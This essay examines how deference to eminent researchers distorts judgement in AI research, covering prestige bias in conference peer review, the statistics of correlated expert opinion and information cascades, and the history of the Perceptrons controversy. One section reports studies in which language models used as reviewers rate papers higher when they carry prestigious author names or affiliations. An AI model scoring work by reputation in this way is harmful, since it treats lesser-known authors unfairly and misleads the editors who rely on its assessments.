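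The same design could test deference on AI risk. Reviewers might receive a paper arguing that the danger is serious, or an equally careful one arguing that it is slight, under Hinton's name, a student's name or no name. Comparing reviews of the same paper under different names would show how far reviewers deferred to Hinton, and comparing reviews of the two anonymous papers would show which conclusion they preferred. But reviewers already know what Hinton thinks, so a reassuring paper under his name would look like a change of mind and might impress them for that reason.

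### What changed when ICLR hid the names

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine learning conference, switched to double-blind review in 2018. It publishes its reviews, even for rejected papers. In *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021) studied the effect of the switch using the records of 5,027 papers, and measured authors' prestige by their past citations.

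Between 2017 and 2018, when review became double-blind, average scores fell for papers by the most prestigious third of authors and did not change significantly for the rest. Nothing similar happened between 2018 and 2019, when review was double-blind in both years. The finding depends on dividing authors into thirds, since a simpler model that tested for a steady effect across all levels of prestige showed no change. The switch had no significant effect on which papers were accepted, probably because most of the prestigious authors' papers had scored well enough to be accepted even with slightly lower scores.

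Reviewers disagreed with one another more when authors' names were hidden, apparently because seeing the names had swayed them in the same direction. If so, three favourable reviews of a famous author's paper were weaker evidence of its quality than three independent opinions would have been.

Papers that ICLR rejected in 2018 also attracted fewer citations over the next two years than those it had rejected in 2017, which suggests that double-blind reviewers were better at identifying weak work. Sun and colleagues also offer another explanation, that new and risky ideas tend to gather citations slowly and famous authors may be able to persuade reviewers to take a chance on them. If so, hiding names would remove one way eminent people help new ideas spread.

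### How much a name is worth on the borderline

Reputation seems to have mattered at ICLR even after the switch. Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *An Open Review of OpenReview*, studied the decisions that area chairs made in 2020, when there were 2,560 submissions. They asked whether papers with the same average score did better if the last author, usually the senior member of the team, had a strong reputation. Their model was

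log(p / (1 − p)) = −13.66 + 2.44S + 0.13R + 0.30T

Here p is the chance of acceptance and S is the average reviewer score. R is the last author's reputation, measured as the logarithm of one plus their average citations per paper. T is 1 if the paper comes from one of the ten top-ranked universities and 0 otherwise.

Take a paper from outside those universities with an average score of 5.45. With a typical last author, it has an even chance of acceptance. Changing only the last author gives these results:

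| Last author | Citations per paper | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Uncited | 0 | 41% |
| Typical | about 18 | 50% |
| Near the top of the field | about 250 | 58% |

Tran and colleagues report the same effect in review points. A last author with a typical number of citations added 0.16 points to a paper's average score compared with an uncited one, and a top-cited last author added 0.29.

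The benefit is smaller for papers that are not borderline. A paper with a 10 percent chance of acceptance with a typical author would have a 13 percent chance with a top one. Luck matters much more than reputation. Reviewers in 2020 could give a score of 1, 3, 6 or 8, so if one of three reviewers gives a 6 instead of a 3, the average rises by one point and the chance of acceptance for a borderline paper rises from 50 to 92 percent. The estimate for reputation is uncertain, and the 58 percent in the table could plausibly be anything from 51 to 65 percent.

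Unlike the finance experiment, this analysis compares different papers, so it can't prove that the author's name made the difference. An area chair who reads a paper closely may see merits that the scores don't reflect, and well-known authors' papers may have more of these merits. The results are also too uneven across institutions to suggest a simple preference for famous ones. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell accounted for most of the top ten's advantage. Google's papers had no significant advantage, and Microsoft's did worse than their scores predicted.

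### How names leak into double-blind review

Reviewers and area chairs can often find out who wrote an anonymous paper by searching for its title, because the authors may already have posted it online. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined 10,416 papers with borderline scores at ICLR between 2019 and 2025. At equal scores, area chairs accepted papers with an author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points more often than papers without one. The gap was 3.4 points when a preprint had revealed the authors before the decision, and 0.2 points when none had.

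In an earlier study, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found less cause for concern. They matched 1,486 ICLR papers that were online before the review deadline with similar papers that were not. In seven of nine versions of their analysis, early posting changed the chance of acceptance by less than 4 percentage points. The effect did not differ significantly between authors with many and few citations, or between higher- and lower-ranked institutions. The two studies are compatible, because Elazar and colleagues included papers that were sure to be accepted or rejected, which would dilute an effect that occurs mainly among borderline papers.

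In November 2025, a software fault at OpenReview, the website that ICLR and other conferences use, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers. Some researchers responded by calling for fully open review. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) examined more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026 and compared papers that had appeared as preprints before review with papers that hadn't.

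Papers from more prestigious institutions received higher ratings whether or not a preprint had revealed the authors' names, but ratings rose more steeply with prestige when one had. From the least to the most prestigious institution, the extra rise was between 0.06 and 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 0.06 figure, which uses only the first author's institution, could be due to chance. The effect was concentrated among papers near the acceptance borderline, where small differences in ratings decide which are accepted.

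Zhao and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because researchers who post preprints tend to come from more prestigious institutions and may write better papers. But the leak could have made the two groups look more alike than they should, if some reviewers learned from it who had written the supposedly anonymous papers.

Area chairs who respond to names may still be guessing accurately about quality. If they held authors from less prestigious institutions to a higher standard, the papers they accepted from those authors should later do better than others with similar scores. Ibrahim and colleagues found no evidence of this in citations or in measures of novelty and disruption. Rejected papers from less prestigious institutions also did no better afterwards than other rejected papers. Area chairs may therefore be using prestige as a fairly reliable clue to quality. This is still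 deference, which double-blind review exists to prevent. It puts an unknown author with an unusually good paper at a disadvantage, because the paper is judged partly by the average quality of other unknown authors' work.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers mostly keep their first judgement of a paper after learning who wrote it. At ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference, reviewers in 2023 saw the authors' names only after submitting a review, and could then revise it. Shah (2023), in *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review*, examined 451 of these reviews. Reviewers changed their overall score in 7.1 percent of cases, and the changes were not significantly related to the rank of the authors' institutions. However, the reviewers knew that someone would analyse their changes, which may have made them more careful.

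Hiding authors' names from reviewers may help outsiders most. In *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, Seeber and Bacchelli (2017) compared 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences. They found that newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of its papers when review was single-blind, meaning that reviewers could see authors' names. Yim and colleagues put the difference at about a factor of two. It was largest for people who had already published elsewhere in computer science, and absent for people new to the whole field. The outsiders who moved into life-science subfields after a star's death were also mostly established researchers from elsewhere. But conferences choose their own review policies, and those that hide names may already have been more open to newcomers.

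### Language models as reviewers

Many reviewers now get help from language models, which can also favour prestigious authors. Between December 2024 and February 2025, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Prestige over merit*) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date. They collected 402,500 responses by having it assess ten published papers from the physical, biological and social sciences under invented author names, each paired with either an elite university (Harvard or Stanford) or a much less prestigious one in the same state.

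Listing a less prestigious university lowered the model's quality scores by about 1 percent when the model acted as an editor and 0.6 percent when it acted as a reviewer. As a reviewer, it also recommended rejection 7.2 percent of the time instead of 6.7 percent, but that result is statistically fragile. The papers were strong and had already passed peer review, so few were close to rejection. Names might matter more for weaker papers.

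Newer models show the same tendency. Zhao and colleagues gave 600 ICLR submissions to five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and described the author either as a less established researcher or as a senior one with over 100,000 citations. Four of the five models rated the senior author's version higher, by 0.2 to 0.6 points. That gap is larger than the one Zhao and colleagues found among human reviewers, but the human reviewers were not given such a description.

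A language model can sometimes identify who wrote a paper even when the names are hidden, although hiding them from a model should be easier than hiding them from a person, since organisers control what it reads. Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, without internet access, could identify who wrote six of their ten papers because earlier versions or news coverage had been in its training data. They had to reword the titles and abstracts to prevent this, which conferences can't easily do for every submission.

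### Who gets read

The top AI conferences now accept thousands of papers a year, so acceptance does not guarantee that a paper will be read. Many researchers rely on a few social media accounts to pick out new work. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied two of the most popular of these accounts on X, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, in *Position*. AK and Komatsuzaki are influential because they choose papers that others want to read, not because of prizes or discoveries.

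Weissburg and his co-authors matched each paper the accounts had shared to one they had not. Paired papers came from the same conference or journal and the same year, covered similar topics, and had similar numbers of authors with similar citation records. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the figures were 31 and 12.

Matching can only account for what researchers can measure. The accounts may just be good at spotting papers that people will want to cite, because the ideas are unusually useful or a well-known company is already promoting the papers. Two papers on the same topic at the same conference can differ greatly in both respects.

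Weissburg and colleagues had reviewers' scores for 939 of the pairs. The shared papers in these pairs had not scored significantly higher than their matches, which suggests that the accounts were not just choosing better work. When the researchers also used the scores to correct for hidden differences between the papers, the apparent effect of sharing shrank but did not disappear.

This check is weaker than it looks, because review scores predict citations poorly. Among the papers ICLR accepted as posters in 2020, Tran and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.17 between a paper's score and how fast it gathered citations. Two papers with the same score can have very different prospects, and someone who follows the field closely may be able to tell which will be cited more.

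Randomised trials avoid this problem because researchers choose at random which papers to promote. Weissburg and colleagues cite two such trials from other fields, neither of which found that social media significantly increased citations. Those results may not apply to AK and Komatsuzaki, who have far larger audiences in a field that uses X heavily. They could test whether their posts increase citations by taking some of the papers they were about to share and posting only a random half.

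## How deference makes many expert opinions count as few

Even after reading a paper, some people may agree with it because of who wrote it. Their agreement adds little to the author's own opinion, so anyone who judges the evidence by how many people agree will think it stronger than it is. Mathematicians and economists have worked out how much this deference can reduce the weight of a group's opinions. Their results apply to any subject, but nobody has measured the quantities needed to use their formulas for AI risk.

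The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the earliest of these results, his jury theorem, in 1785. It applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers and each member is right more than half the time, independently of the rest. As the group grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its probability of being right approaches certainty.

If 11 researchers judge a question independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time. But suppose a better-informed colleague, who is right 80 percent of the time, answers first and all 11 adopt that answer. Each of them has acted sensibly, since the colleague is more likely to be right than they are. But the vote now only repeats the colleague's opinion, so the group is right just 80 percent of the time.

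Deference also makes the vote misleading to outsiders. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a 7–4 majority among the independent researchers is right 93 percent of the time. The followers' unanimous vote looks far more convincing but is right only 80 percent of the time.

Milder deference may do no harm. Suppose each member follows the leader with probability f and otherwise decides alone, with a 70 percent chance of being right. When the leader is wrong, a member is right with probability 0.7(1 − f), which is above one half if f is below about 29 percent. A large crowd will then outvote the leader's mistakes. If f is 40 percent, a large crowd goes wrong almost every time the leader does, just as it would if everybody followed. Estlund likewise argues in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that the presence of an opinion leader does not necessarily make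 voters dependent.

If members are right less than half the time, Condorcet's theorem implies that extra votes make a wrong majority more likely. Nobody knows whether machine learning researchers are right more or less than half the time when they predict if people will keep control of AI. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) also see a tension between the theorem's two requirements, independence and competence. Researchers who share evidence may make independent mistakes in interpreting it. But if the evidence is misleading, most of them will probably be wrong, and asking more of them will not help.

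### What a small correlation costs

Forecasts about AI are often probabilities or dates, not votes, so it is useful to know how far the average of many estimates is likely to be from the truth. Suppose that each of n experts makes an error that is zero on average and has variance σ², meaning that the average squared error is σ². Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The variance of the experts' average is

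[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The term nσ² comes from the experts' separate errors, and n(n − 1)rσ² from the overlap between every pair of them. The average of m independent experts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With 1,000 experts and a correlation of 0.1, m is 1,000/100.9, or about 10.

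| Experts | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The value of m cannot exceed 1/r, however many experts there are. Adding experts reduces the part of the error peculiar to each, but *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the shared part as constant regardless of their number. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the problem more generally and found that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low".

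Light copying is enough to produce a correlation of 0.1 between experts' errors. Suppose that every expert gives three quarters of the weight to their own judgement and one quarter to the opinion of the same, equally accurate leader. The correlation between their errors is then (1/4)² / [(3/4)² + (1/4)²] = 0.1. Each expert's typical error falls by about a fifth, because their own error and the leader's partly cancel. Yet the average of 1,000 such experts' opinions has a typical error about eight times as large as it would have been if they had ignored the leader.

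Experts can also share errors without copying anyone, for instance because they learned from the same textbooks. We can't infer r, the correlation between their errors, from agreement alone, since independent experts who are all well informed will agree too. Estimating r would require many similar questions with known answers, which we don't have for existential risk. A public statement with hundreds of signatures could therefore be as strong evidence as hundreds of independent opinions, or only a handful.

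### How a cascade starts

When people give their opinions one after another, a group can reach the wrong conclusion even if nobody has special standing. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons perfectly. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), illustrates the argument with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol.

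Suppose some researchers must say in turn whether a certain danger from AI is serious. Before they consider any evidence, yes and no are equally likely to be correct. Each researcher has some private evidence, which points to the correct answer 70 percent of the time, and hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

Ann has only her own evidence, which points to yes, so she says yes. Everyone can now infer what her evidence was. If Bob's evidence also points to yes, he agrees with her. If it points to no, it exactly cancels hers, and he tosses a coin. Suppose he also says yes.

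Carol's evidence points to no. It cancels Ann's, so Carol has only Bob's answer to go on. Bob would have said yes with probability 0.85 if the danger were serious (0.70 from his evidence and 0.15 from the coin), and with probability 0.65 if it were not. His yes is therefore weak evidence that the danger is serious, and Carol puts the chance at 57 percent. She says yes, and would have done so whatever her own evidence was.

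Dan speaks next and realises that he can't infer anything about Carol's evidence from her answer. He is in the same position as she was, so he also says yes, and so does everyone after him. This pattern is called an information cascade. A thousand people may agree, but their agreement is based only on Ann's evidence and part of Bob's.

Cascades start quickly. With evidence of this quality, one has begun after two speakers 79 percent of the time, and the chance that ten people speak without starting one is less than 1 in 2,000. If p is the probability that one person's evidence is right, the probability that the cascade is right is

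p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

For p = 0.7 this is 75 percent, so later speakers do only slightly better than they would have alone, and much worse than a majority vote of 11 independent voters.

A slightly better-informed leader can make the group less accurate. If the first speaker is known to be right 71 percent of the time and everyone else 70, Bob has no reason to toss a coin when he disagrees. He defers at once, everyone after him defers too, and the whole group is right 71 percent of the time instead of 75. A leader who is right 80 percent of the time would improve on the ordinary cascade. But if others believe the leader is right 80 percent of the time and the leader is actually right 70 percent of the time, the group is also right only 70 percent of the time. The effect of deferring to leading AI researchers therefore depends heavily on whether people who excel at building neural networks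 are also more accurate about their risks.

Cascades are also fragile, because everyone involved knows how little evidence supports them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed that a single piece of public evidence, slightly weaker than what one person knows privately, can make people consult their own evidence again. They give a possible example from a New Mexico village, where 60 percent of the 84 corn growers had switched by 1947 to a hybrid seed that yielded three times as much as the old one. Two years later only 3 percent still used it, because the villagers had decided that its corn tasted worse.

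How quickly opinion on AI risk responds to public evidence is one way to tell a cascade from entrenchment. If opinion were a cascade, modest evidence could shift it quickly, whereas an entrenched view would shift more slowly.

The model fits some parts of the AI debate better than others. If Carol could examine Ann's and Bob's evidence instead of hearing only their answers, the group would keep learning and would eventually get the right answer. Researchers make this possible when they publish detailed arguments. Precise answers also help. If Carol could say "57 percent" instead of "yes," Dan could work out that her own evidence had pointed to no. Cascades are therefore a greater danger among people who hear only whether a famous researcher is worried than among those who read the researcher's reasons.

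### How small amounts of attention add up

Researchers usually discuss a subject many times, and repetition gives prominent people another advantage. Golub and Jackson (2007; final version 2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied a model in which each person starts with an independent estimate. In every round, each person replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the current estimates of the people they listen to, possibly including themselves. They use the same weights each time and don't adjust for having heard the same opinion before.

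Under fairly mild conditions, everyone ends up with the same estimate, which is a weighted average of the opinions they started with. A person's weight in that average is their influence, s. If Tᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j in each round, then

sⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢTᵢⱼ

In words, people are influential if influential people listen to them. Google's method of ranking web pages uses the same principle.

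A hypothetical group of one leader and 999 followers revises its opinions in rounds. In each round, every follower gives the leader's opinion a weight of 3 percent and their own 97 percent. The leader gives the followers' opinions a total weight of 7 percent, spread evenly, and their own 93 percent. The leader's share of influence over the final consensus, s, satisfies s = 0.03(1 − s) + 0.93s, so the leader determines 30 percent of the consensus. This happens even though no follower gave the leader more than 3 percent in any round, and the leader gave the followers more total weight than each of them gave the leader.

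If everyone's starting estimate is equally accurate, the effective number of opinions is 1 divided by the sum of the squared influences:

m = 1 / [0.3² + 999 × (0.7/999)²] ≈ 11

This crowd of 1,000 counts as about 11 independent people, and so would a crowd of a million with the same leader. Golub and Jackson proved more generally that, as a crowd grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero.

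The same problem arises when everyone outside a small group of prominent people gives that group some minimum of attention, even indirectly. This could be true of a few laureates, or of the founders of a close-knit community such as AI alignment. Golub and Jackson also found that how fast a crowd agrees is unrelated to whether it is right.

In their model everyone starts with an opinion, but most people had none about existential risk from AI until someone raised the subject. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, in *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, extended the model to include people who start without an opinion. They found that a person's influence is roughly proportional to the number of uninformed people who first hear of the subject through them. On this account, a famous scientist who warns the general public gains influence just by being the first person many of them hear on the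 subject.

Real researchers are less naive than this. They can notice when they are hearing the same argument again, and they may stop listening to someone who keeps making mistakes. But they have few chances to catch mistakes in predictions about existential risk, and they can't easily tell whether a colleague's worry is original or came from Hinton.

### What happened in the laboratory

Experiments on social influence have produced conflicting results. In 2011, Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Participants answered over five rounds. Between rounds, some saw the average of their group's estimates, some saw every estimate, and some saw neither.

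Participants who saw other people's answers gave more similar answers, but they did not become more accurate as a group. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) describes the result more strongly, reporting that the groups moved further from the truth. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls the finding surprising because earlier research had found that people became more accurate when they received others' arguments or statistics about others' estimates.

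Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether the pattern of communication affects the accuracy of group estimates. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network where everyone was equally connected, a centralised network with a prominent member, or a control group with no communication. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, the tasks included guessing the calories in food. Group estimates became more accurate in the decentralised networks and less accurate in the centralised ones.

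An average can improve through discussion if people with better estimates are less willing to change them. Suppose the true answer is 100, and two people guess 100 and 140. Their average is 120. If the accurate person doesn't move and the other moves halfway, the average falls to 110. Influence helps here because both people have equal access to each other and the more accurate person is also more confident. The average may not improve if people move towards a prominent person regardless of how accurate that person is.

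In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues tried to reconcile the conflicting findings by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that centralised influence could help or harm, depending on the spread of people's first guesses. If ten people guess 100 and one guesses 10,000, the average is 1,000. Following one person chosen at random would usually give a much better answer. When the first guesses contained few extreme values, groups with decentralised influence did better.

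This is a weak argument for deferring to eminent people. In the model of Almaatouq and colleagues, the influential person is influential by chance, and the benefit comes from ignoring a few wild guesses, which taking the median (the middle estimate) would also do. Extreme guesses may be a bigger problem for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which have no upper limit, than for the probability of a catastrophe, which cannot exceed 100 percent. All four experiments also used questions with numerical answers that could be checked, and the participants were not experts with careers to protect.

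### Whether scientists can share too much

Even without deference, a community can give up on a good idea too early if everybody sees the same discouraging results. Zollman (2007) showed this with computer simulations in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*. The simulated agents are like doctors choosing between an old drug that works 50 percent of the time and a new one that works 50.1 percent of the time. The doctors don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor picks the drug they currently think is better, gives it to 1,000 patients, and shares the results with the colleagues they are connected to.

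A new drug that is better than the old one will sometimes do badly by chance. If every doctor sees every result, one unlucky run can lead all of them to abandon it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If each doctor hears only from two neighbours, the bad news spreads slowly, and someone is more likely to keep using the new drug until its advantage shows. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right. A wheel-shaped network, in which everyone also hears from one central person, fell between the ring of neighbours and the fully connected network.

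Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) repeated the simulations with different parameter values and found that the advantage of sparse communication mostly disappeared. With ten doctors, the advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the new drug worked 51 percent of the time, and to zero at 52.5 percent. In groups of 100, using Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected community got the right answer 99.12 percent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The ring was right every time but took 1,977 rounds.

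Limiting communication therefore helped only on problems made hard by nearly equal options, few researchers or scarce data. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies, such as having some researchers keep testing unpopular ideas, or demanding more data before anyone abandons an idea. Both protect the minority view without requiring scientists to ignore good evidence.

Research on AI alignment may be hard in this sense, because the community is small and it is difficult to tell which methods would work on much more capable systems. If a leading researcher's failed attempt persuades everyone to drop a method, the field may never test it properly. The simulations are less relevant to whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because researchers cannot test that repeatedly and count the results.

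### Why deferring is often right

People still have good reason to defer to specialists on some questions. A view on existential risk may depend on how neural networks learn, how companies behave and whether governments can cooperate, and nobody has time to master all of these subjects. Someone who refuses to rely on specialists will be wrong more often and will waste effort repeating their work.

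Following the majority can also be a sensible way to use other people's evidence. Zollman (2010), in *Social structure and the effects of conformity*, found that conformity sometimes makes people more reliable, and *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) explains that it can work as a shortcut for pooling independent data. In Condorcet's example, a newcomer who is right 70 percent of the time alone would be right 92 percent of the time by adopting the majority view of the 11 independent researchers. The newcomer would gain less if those researchers had also followed a majority instead of forming their own views.

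How much weight a leader's estimate deserves depends on whether it is used to improve one expert's estimate or to combine the estimates of many. Suppose a leader's estimate is as informative as those of ten ordinary experts put together. An ordinary expert who has only that estimate and their own should give the leader's 10/11 of the weight, or about 91 percent. Someone averaging the independent estimates of the leader and 1,000 ordinary experts should give the leader's only about 1 percent. If all 1,000 experts sensibly give the leader's estimate 91 percent and someone then averages their answers, the average is only as informative as about 12 independent ordinary estimates. Averaging the independent estimates instead would have been as informative as about 1,010.

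For the same reason, people who trust their own evidence more than they should can improve the decisions of those who come after them, according to Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues. In the earlier example, if Bob always followed his own evidence instead of tossing a coin, Carol would learn exactly what he knew. A dissenter on AI risk who is wrong can still give colleagues information that deference would have hidden.

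### Reporting two opinions

People can keep the benefits of deference and avoid much of the harm by separately stating what their own reasoning suggests and what they believe after considering other people's views. They can act on what they believe overall, and anyone combining many experts' judgements can use what each expert's own reasoning suggests.

Suppose a researcher's own reasoning gives a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, but she raises this to 20 percent because Hinton and Bengio are much more worried. If she answers "20 percent" in a survey, the survey counts Hinton's and Bengio's opinions again through her answer. If she reports both numbers, the survey can count each person once. Readers can also compare the two sets of answers to see how much of an apparent consensus comes from deference. And she can disagree with eminent colleagues without claiming that she is more likely to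 be right.

The order in which people speak matters too. Bikhchandani and colleagues report in the 2021 review that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, and that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still do. This stops junior judges from copying senior ones, but they can still copy each other, and cascades may form before the senior judges speak. Having everyone write down an opinion before hearing anyone else's is safer.

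Even then, people cannot easily remove the influence of what they have already read, as Gowers admitted. Answering privately will reduce the correlation between experts' errors without eliminating it, but even a partial reduction helps. If 1,000 experts lowered the correlation from 0.1 to 0.01, their opinions would count as about 91 independent ones instead of 10.

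## How eminent critics and defenders shaped the fate of neural networks

Neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, were out of favour for much of their history. Most AI researchers had given up on them by the end of the 1960s. In a popular account, this was the fault of two eminent critics at MIT, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose book *Perceptrons* came out in 1969. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), which makes this the best-documented case of authority influencing the direction of machine learning. His interviews support only part of the popular account.

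### What Minsky and Papert proved

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, designed the perceptron in the late 1950s as a machine that would learn to sort pictures. A grid of light sensors, the "retina", feeds a layer of intermediate units through fixed connections. Those units feed an output unit through connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. The output unit adds up the weighted signals and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. When it gives a wrong answer, a simple rule adjusts the weights. If any set of weights solves the task, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections.

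For some tasks no such set exists. The simplest is the exclusive-or function, which is true when one of two inputs is on but not both. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ be 0 or 1, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. The unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, so it would have to meet four conditions:

- neither input on, stay silent: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on, fire: w₁ > θ
- only the second on, fire: w₂ > θ
- both on, stay silent: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

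The middle two conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so the last condition fails.

One extra "hidden" unit solves the problem. Suppose it fires only when both inputs are on, and sends −2 to the output unit. If both inputs have a weight of 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, the output fires for either input alone but not for both. A person could work out these weights by hand, but researchers lacked a dependable rule by which a network with several adjustable layers could learn them.

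Specialists already knew this. J. K. Hawkins had used exclusive-or to explain the limits of single-layer networks in a 1961 review. Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons whose intermediate units each take input from only part of the retina. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even, which is exclusive-or on a larger scale, only if at least one unit takes input from the whole retina. To tell whether a figure is connected, it needs units that take input from larger areas as the retina grows. The perceptron was supposed to work by combining many small, local observations, and that approach fails on these tasks.

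Minsky and Papert offered no comparable proofs about networks with more adjustable layers, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile." They called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

### How a guess became a verdict

Rosenblatt and Minsky had been at the same high school in New York, and colleagues remembered their quarrels at conferences as entertainment. Publicity made the quarrels worse. In 1958 the US Navy, which funded Rosenblatt, showed the press a simulated perceptron that had learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

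Minsky had worked on neural networks himself and had come to prefer symbolic AI. He and Papert began their study around 1963, partly because they thought work on neural networks was a waste of money and effort. Papert later acknowledged "some hostility" behind their study.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argued that people came to see *Perceptrons* as a verdict on all neural networks because symbolic AI was establishing itself at the time, with its own leaders and funding. A new field benefits when people believe it has no serious rival. The editors of the leading early collection of AI papers, published in 1963, left out neural networks, whose progress they called "barely discernible".

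The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) provided about 75 percent of American AI funding in the decade from 1964. The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that ARPA gave this money to a few well-connected groups without formal competitive review. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office, had taught at MIT, funded it generously and later returned to its faculty. Rosenblatt never won ARPA money on that scale. He was still working on perceptrons when he died in a boating accident in 1971, at age 43.

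Others left neural networks and did well. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute hired one of Minsky's students to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and built the famous robot Shakey. Rosen told Olazaran that it still took him up to two years to persuade ARPA to pay, because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons. Bernard Widrow of Stanford applied the learning rule he had developed for neural networks to antennas and other signal-processing equipment. Engineers later built the rule into modems around the world.

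Defenders of neural networks answered the book. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, wrote in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the finished structure. He added that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. His review had little effect, and readers trusted the book's guess about larger networks as much as its theorems, though only the theorems had been proved. In 1981 Minsky said of the thousands of earlier papers on perceptrons that "our book put a stop to those". In 1988, when neural networks were popular again, Papert complained that AI researchers had wrongly taken the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad". He also mocked the standard history as a fairy tale with him as a character (*One AI or Many?*, Papert, 1988).

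### Whether the critics made the difference

The dates are evidence against the idea that the book ended research on neural networks. Widrow's group and Rosen's had both moved on by about 1966, three years before it appeared. Widrow said his group moved on because it had "tried, and tried, and tried" to train networks with several adjustable layers and had never succeeded. Rosen's group failed at the same problem. A Navy official recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before 1969. A colleague at Cornell blamed the loss of Rosenblatt's last grants on the Mansfield amendment, in which Congress required military research money to serve a military need.

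Minsky's objections had circulated since the late 1950s, and he had consulted for Rosen's group, so he may have influenced these decisions without the book. But a machine's failure to learn is reason enough for a researcher to try something else, even without an eminent critic's objections.

Computers were also too weak. Rosenblatt's first machine had 512 intermediate units and 8 outputs, allowing at most 4,096 adjustable connections. Marshall Yovits, who had funded it for the Navy, thought that building a much larger one with the electronics of the time would have been pointless. A reader of the online essay *The Perceptron Controversy* similarly argues that later computers were affordable because they reused one small circuit for every calculation, whereas a neural network built as a parallel machine would have needed far more silicon than most people could pay for.

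Olazaran's theory can't settle how much these obstacles mattered. He follows a school of sociology which holds that the outcome of a controversy decides which side is technically superior, so technical superiority cannot explain the outcome. Anyone who starts from this principle has ruled out the technical explanation before looking at the evidence. His interviews are more useful, and several of them favour the explanation he rejects.

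Still, authority was partly responsible for the technical obstacles. Symbolic AI laboratories had privileged access to computers, while Rosen's group did not get one for simulations until 1964. The missing training method required no new mathematics. Paul Werbos described its central calculation in a Harvard thesis in 1974, but hardly anyone noticed.

AI as a whole grew quickly in the mid-1970s, though very few people in the field worked on neural networks. Membership of the main American AI society rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, according to Communications of the ACM. This growth casts doubt on the common belief, reported in a Triple Ampersand essay (2020), that the book led to an "AI winter" in which research stopped for a decade and a half.

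Europe offers a rough comparison, because researchers there faced the same technical obstacles but symbolic AI was less dominant. Neural network research stayed relatively strong in Europe through the 1970s, although much of it aimed to explain the brain rather than build intelligent machines. The evidence suggests that researchers left the field in the mid-1960s because they lacked a training method, and that the authority of symbolic AI helps explain why so few returned over the next fifteen years.

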